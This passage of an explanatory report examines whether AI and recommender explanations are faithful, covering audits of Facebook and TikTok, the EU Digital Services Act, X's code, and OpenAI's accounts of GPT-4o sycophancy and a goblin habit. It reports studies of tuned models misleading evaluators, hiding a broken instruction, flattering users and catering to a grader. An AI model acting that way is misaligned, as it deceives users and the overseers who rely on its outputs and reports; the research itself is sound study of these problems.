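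The experiment also gave the model an unusually strong incentive to hide the cause, because disclosing it would reveal that the model had broken an instruction. A chatbot that prefers numbered lists has broken no rule, so a reward model may have no reason to penalise it for disclosing that preference. The experiment's labels came from reward models rather than directly from people. Ferreira and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that tuning can make explanations less faithful, but not that it usually does.

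### Do tuned models mislead their evaluators?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether tuning models with reinforcement learning from human feedback makes people more likely to accept their wrong answers. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote computer programs. People judged the models' work from before and after tuning, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They approved of more of the work after tuning in all three experiments, although the models' accuracy barely improved.

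| Experiment | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs people approved before tuning | Wrong outputs people approved after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the code behind this result, which had looked like strong evidence for the last step of the argument. The reward models for the story questions never received the stories, so they couldn't check answers and could only reward arguments that sounded right. The language model received only the beginning of each story, which left out the information it needed in about 86% to 88% of cases. The model could therefore still learn to argue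 well even though it could hardly learn to answer correctly.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, gave both models the full stories, and switched to a newer language model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during tuning. When they cut the stories short again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from having the full story.

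They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retest the other two experiments, so they haven't shown that people would judge the corrected model's wrong answers more accurately. A model can become more accurate overall while its remaining errors become more convincing. The programming experiment has other problems. About a third of its prompts were cut short, and Wen and colleagues based the reward on passing each problem's two simplest tests, to imitate how people check programs, instead of using a reward model trained on human choices.

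The evidence is therefore weakest for the step from less faithful explanations to more misled people. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in production systems trained on user feedback. They question how strong the incentive is in standard RLHF, where the feedback comes from annotators.

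## Explanations given by systems in public use

Most of the researchers discussed in the earlier sections could run or retrain the systems they studied. Far more people see the explanations that Facebook, TikTok, ChatGPT and their developers give, but outsiders can't run or retrain these systems. They can still detect some false explanations by controlling what data a service has about an account.

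### How an outside audit works

An algorithm audit, as *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes it, means sending an algorithm many inputs and drawing conclusions about its hidden workings from the outputs. Auditors often use sock puppets, which are accounts that a script operates as though they belonged to real people. An audit of explanations can have four steps:

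1. Create new accounts, so that no earlier activity affects the results.
2. Have each account follow a script and log everything it does. One might like certain videos while another only watches.
3. Record what the service recommends and the reason it gives.
4. Compare the reason with the log.

If a site attributes a recommendation to an account's comments on similar videos, but the account's log contains no comments, the explanation is false. Even when the log contains such comments, the explanation could be true, but the comments may have had no effect on the recommendation. To test whether they did, auditors would need a second account with the same history except for the comments.

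### Facebook's reasons for showing an ad

Facebook lets advertisers choose an audience by its attributes, such as an interest in video games. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested the site's "Why am I seeing this?" explanations by running their own ad campaigns, so they knew which attributes they had chosen. They aimed the campaigns at 35 volunteers whose browsers recorded each ad and its explanation. Ninety-six campaigns reached at least one volunteer and produced 254 explanations.

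A complete explanation of an ad would list every attribute that the advertiser targeted and the user had. In 79 campaigns, Andreou and colleagues targeted users who had two or three specified attributes, and Facebook's explanations never named more than one.

When an ad's targeting attributes were all of the same type, Facebook named the most common one in all 52 explanations. For an ad aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), it named video games. The most common attribute is the least informative to users, because it excludes the fewest people. Andreou and colleagues warn that an advertiser could hide a sensitive criterion by adding one that nearly everybody meets, such as using Facebook on a mobile device. But in their other results, Facebook named demographic attributes and interests ahead of behaviours, so adding a common behaviour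 should hide only another behaviour.

A correct explanation of why a user saw an ad would list only attributes that the advertiser used. Andreou and colleagues ran 65 Facebook ad campaigns without choosing a location, but every explanation still suggested that the advertiser might want to reach people living in or near a particular place, which was always the user's current location. Because Facebook introduced this suggestion with the words "There may be other reasons", the researchers call it misleading rather than incorrect.

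Thirty-five volunteers are too few to represent Facebook's users, but one counterexample shows that explanations aren't always complete. The experiments tested only the advertiser's choice of audience. Which member of that audience sees the ad also depends on rival bids and Facebook's matching algorithm, which neither the explanations nor the experiments covered.

Facebook also explained how it had inferred people's interests, but about 97% of 9,929 explanations didn't identify the specific action responsible. A user might learn that they had liked a page related to pizza, but not which page, so they wouldn't know what to unlike.

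### TikTok's reasons for showing a video

TikTok introduced a tool to help people understand why it had recommended a particular video, according to the announcement quoted in Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them*. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) used sock puppet accounts to check these explanations against the videos' metadata and the accounts' behaviour. Some accounts only watched videos, while others liked them, shared them or followed their creators.

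Every explanation included generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". This may be true, and popularity may well affect the ranking, but it can't explain why TikTok chose this video over an equally popular one.

Many of the personal reasons were false. One account that had never commented on anything got the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of its recommendations. TikTok may have chosen the phrase from a list without checking the account's history, or used it loosely for some other sign of interest. Auditors can't tell which from outside. Ordinary users would be less likely than auditors to notice the error, because most people who have used TikTok for a while can't remember everything they have commented on.

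### How quickly the findings expire

Audits describe a service at one moment. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat earlier sock-puppet studies of what personalizes the feed, the oldest more than three and a half years old. They found that the feed had changed a lot, though they didn't retest the explanations of it. Earlier studies found that following a creator affected recommendations most, whereas Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video did. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were now 10% similar on average, compared with 35% in the oldest study.

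Not all of this reflects a change in TikTok's algorithm, because the videos had changed, and Mosnar and colleagues found that a different measure of similarity could lead to a different conclusion. One earlier team's code was incomplete, and another's was no longer available. TikTok also banned five of the new accounts during the audit and 15 more afterwards. Repeating the work took about nine person-months.

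The researchers also requested the data that TikTok held about their accounts, as European data protection law allows. The record of what the accounts had watched matched the logs almost exactly, but for most accounts the data contained no likes or follows. Likes and follows were also missing for ordinary accounts used only through the website. This gap affects the comparison of explanations with logs.

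An auditor might therefore fault an explanation for omitting a like that TikTok never recorded. The finding about comments doesn't have this weakness, because it concerns an action the account never took.

Nobody can now check whether TikTok has corrected that error in the original tool. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reports that the explanations Mousavi and colleagues studied have since disappeared.

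### Whether acting on a reason changes anything

Suppose TikTok correctly tells someone that it recommended a betting video because they had watched others. If they want to stop seeing such videos, the explanation is useful only if they can act on it. TikTok offers a "Not interested" button, which users can find in the "Share" menu or by holding a finger on the video.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested the button on videos about cooking, fitness and sports betting. They developed a way to clone an account by copying the data that TikTok's app sends about what the account has watched and resending it as if from a new account. In a check, the clones' feeds contained about as many cooking videos as the original's. Auditors can therefore run a counterfactual test without access to TikTok's software, by treating accounts with the same history differently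 and comparing the results.

The experiment had three phases of 200 videos each:

1. An account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, then watched every video on that topic in its feed and skipped the rest.
2. Clones of this account either skipped videos on the topic or watched them and marked each one "Not interested".
3. Some clones carried on as before, while others went back to watching videos on the topic.

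In a preliminary test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching them, 16% for clones that skipped them and 4.75% for clones that used the button. The last figure didn't differ significantly from the share for accounts with no interest in cooking, so the button worked while the clones kept using it.

Kaplan and colleagues then ran the full experiment five times for each topic. They counted a relapse when a clone that had gone back to watching saw significantly more videos on the topic than one that had not.

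| Topic | Button worked better than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after using the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button's effect often lasted, but renewed watching overrode it in a third of the runs. Someone who has become interested in cooking again may want this. It is worse for someone trying to stop gambling, who may watch a few betting videos in a weak moment and then get more of them.

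The clones that relapsed watched every video on the topic, so the results don't show what happens to someone who stops pressing the button. Real users also like, share and comment, and they may develop new interests that crowd out the old one. Kaplan and colleagues add that a statistically significant reduction may still be much smaller than users expect.

### What users make of the reasons

*Understanding the “Why”* (Alam, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 120 people judged explanations from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X in written scenarios. People who knew more about algorithms rated the explanations more favourably, and this knowledge mattered more than the platform or the style of explanation. Participants were generally satisfied, but many doubted that platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work.

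Alam and colleagues conclude that users need to understand algorithms to interpret explanations. That may be true, but someone who reads an explanation in a scenario has no account history to check it against, so they can't tell whether a reason such as "You commented on similar videos" is false, however much they know about algorithms. The participants' doubts were well founded, but as in the experiments on trust, approval of an explanation is poor evidence that it is faithful.

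### What European law requires platforms to disclose

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to describe in plain language, in their terms and conditions, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing those parameters. The description must cover at least the criteria that matter most in deciding what a user sees and the reasons for their relative importance. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them easily at any time.

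*The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the rules on advertising, points out that the duty to explain recommenders in Article 27 concerns how they work in general, while Article 26 requires information about individual ads. On that reading, a platform could comply with Article 27 by stating that watch time matters more than likes, without telling anyone why it recommended a particular video.

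The largest platforms must also undergo an independent audit every year. Solarova and colleagues compared the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, including how auditors checked that users could choose between recommender options. YouTube's auditors reported that the options influenced the recommendations, but not by how much. Facebook and Instagram's auditors confirmed that the options were available and easy to reach. TikTok's auditors said they lacked the evidence to judge whether the options worked properly throughout the audit period.

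TikTok's auditors reached negative conclusions where they admitted such limits, while the other platforms' auditors reached positive ones despite similar difficulties. A platform might therefore look better because its auditors accepted weaker evidence. Solarova and colleagues also warn against using a platform's own explanations to check its compliance, since those explanations may be false. They recommend sock-puppet tests, which could measure how much an option changes a feed, as Kaplan and colleagues did for TikTok's button.

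### What X's published code leaves out

X has published much of its recommender's code, which is more than Article 27 requires. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced each decision back from the timeline users see through about 615,000 lines of code. They found 13 places where code that X still uses depends on a model, list or setting missing from the release.

The most important gap for an explanation concerns the ranking. A model outside the release predicts the chance that the user will like a post, reply to it, repost it and so on. X then adds up these predictions:

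score = w₁ × chance of a like + w₂ × chance of a reply + …

The published code sets all 30 weights to 0 by default, and X supplies the real values separately. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If likes and replies count equally, A ranks higher, with a score of 0.11 to B's 0.08. X's 2023 documentation reportedly gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, which would put B ahead, 0.86 to 0.37. Readers of the code can tell that replies can affect the ranking, but not whether they put B first.

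Outsiders also can't tell whether a blue checkmark, which users can buy, now raises or lowers a post's score. In 2023, if the author had a checkmark, the code multiplied the score by 4 for the author's followers and by 2 for everyone else. Those multipliers no longer operate, but the ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status.

Old code can also mislead auditors. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 settings in files that the timeline no longer uses, which they would have counted as gaps if they hadn't checked. Outsiders also can't confirm that a company runs the code it publishes. The Act gives approved researchers a right to request non-public data about systemic risks. Bekavac and Mayer suggest requesting data such as the model's scores for matched posts with and without a checkmark.

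### OpenAI's account of GPT-4o's flattery

Developers of language models sometimes publish their own investigations when a model acquires a preference they didn't intend. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

OpenAI first blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of newer data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings had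 probably made the problem worse.

This is a plausible cause, since people may approve of a reply because it agrees with them. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements to support it. Withdrawing the update restored the earlier behaviour, which is good evidence that something in the update was responsible, but not that the ratings were. OpenAI could have separated the effects of the changes by training the model again without the new reward, but its account doesn't mention such a test.

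The account does explain why OpenAI missed the problem. Standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. None of the checks before release tested for sycophancy. OpenAI relied partly on users' approval both to train the model and to decide to release it, so a preference for pleasing users could pass both stages.

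Outsiders could see the flattery but couldn't examine the reward signals. The discussion in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* includes a comment from Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee who considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. Such a comment can make the company's explanation more or less believable, but it is not a test of that explanation.

### OpenAI's account of the goblins

A case from 2026 came with better evidence. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures unusually often. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that some users noticed the mentions increase further after GPT-5.4's release.

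OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures to a reward used in training the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles that users could choose. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, the company compared training answers that contained words like "goblin" with answers that didn't. One reward signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures than to otherwise similar ones. The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI attributes the spread to later training that reinforced it.

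OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* also tracks how often the creatures appeared in the models' answers over time. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March. The drop is limited evidence about training, because retiring the personality also removed an instruction to use language playfully. But GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality and still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, so that instruction can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI says it started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause.

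Comparing the scores comes close to a counterfactual test of what the reward favoured. But the answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and may have scored higher for that reason. OpenAI could check by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again. For later training, it removed the reward and filtered out examples containing creature words. If goblins disappear from later models' answers, that will show that the combination of measures worked, but not how much each contributed.

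*How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* (Bogdanovici) lists what OpenAI left out of its account, including absolute rates, confidence intervals and the share of the effect due to each suspected cause. Outsiders can count mentions of goblins in a model's answers, but they can't repeat OpenAI's main comparison without the reward signal or the training examples.

Even developers with full access can misread a change in behaviour. OpenAI's alignment blog gives the example of a model trained to believe that its grader prefers a particular way of writing code. If the model starts writing code that way, it may be trying to satisfy the grader, it may have inferred that users want the same thing, or the training may have made that style more salient. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers make the grader's wishes conflict with those of the user or the developer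 and see which the model follows.

### What outsiders can check

An outsider's chances depend on which kind of "why" they are asking about.

| Question | Recommender | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Why did it give this output? | Compare the stated reason with an account's log, or change one action in a clone | Change the prompt and see whether the answer changes |
| What does it favour in general? | Run many accounts | Send many prompts |
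| What in training made it favour that? | Requires other users' data and the ability to retrain | Requires the preference data or reward signals and the ability to retrain |

Outsiders can investigate the first two questions for both kinds of system, as the experiments with hints in prompts did for language models. A recommender's explanation is easier to refute if it cites something the user did, because the user or an auditor may have a record of it. OpenAI's explanations cite rewards and training examples that only the company has. If it had attributed the goblins to the wrong reward, outsiders would have had no records to show the error.

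Outsiders usually can't answer the third question, because even influence functions need the training data. Researchers can test reward models that developers have released, but those may differ from the ones used to train a commercial chatbot. Article 27 covers recommender systems on online platforms and doesn't require a developer to disclose what a chatbot's training rewarded.

Researchers in both fields can also lose access to what they study. TikTok removed the explanations that Mousavi and colleagues had tested, and OpenAI withdrew the version of GPT-4o that flattered people. Researchers can now test new ideas about either only on saved outputs.

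Companies could allow more checking without publishing everything. Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X for the scores of matched posts with and without a checkmark, and the same kind of request would work for a chatbot. OpenAI could let approved researchers submit pairs of answers that differ only in the word "goblin" and see each answer's score. The researchers could then test what the reward favoured without seeing the model's parameters or anyone's conversations, but they would still have to trust that OpenAI had used the same reward in training.
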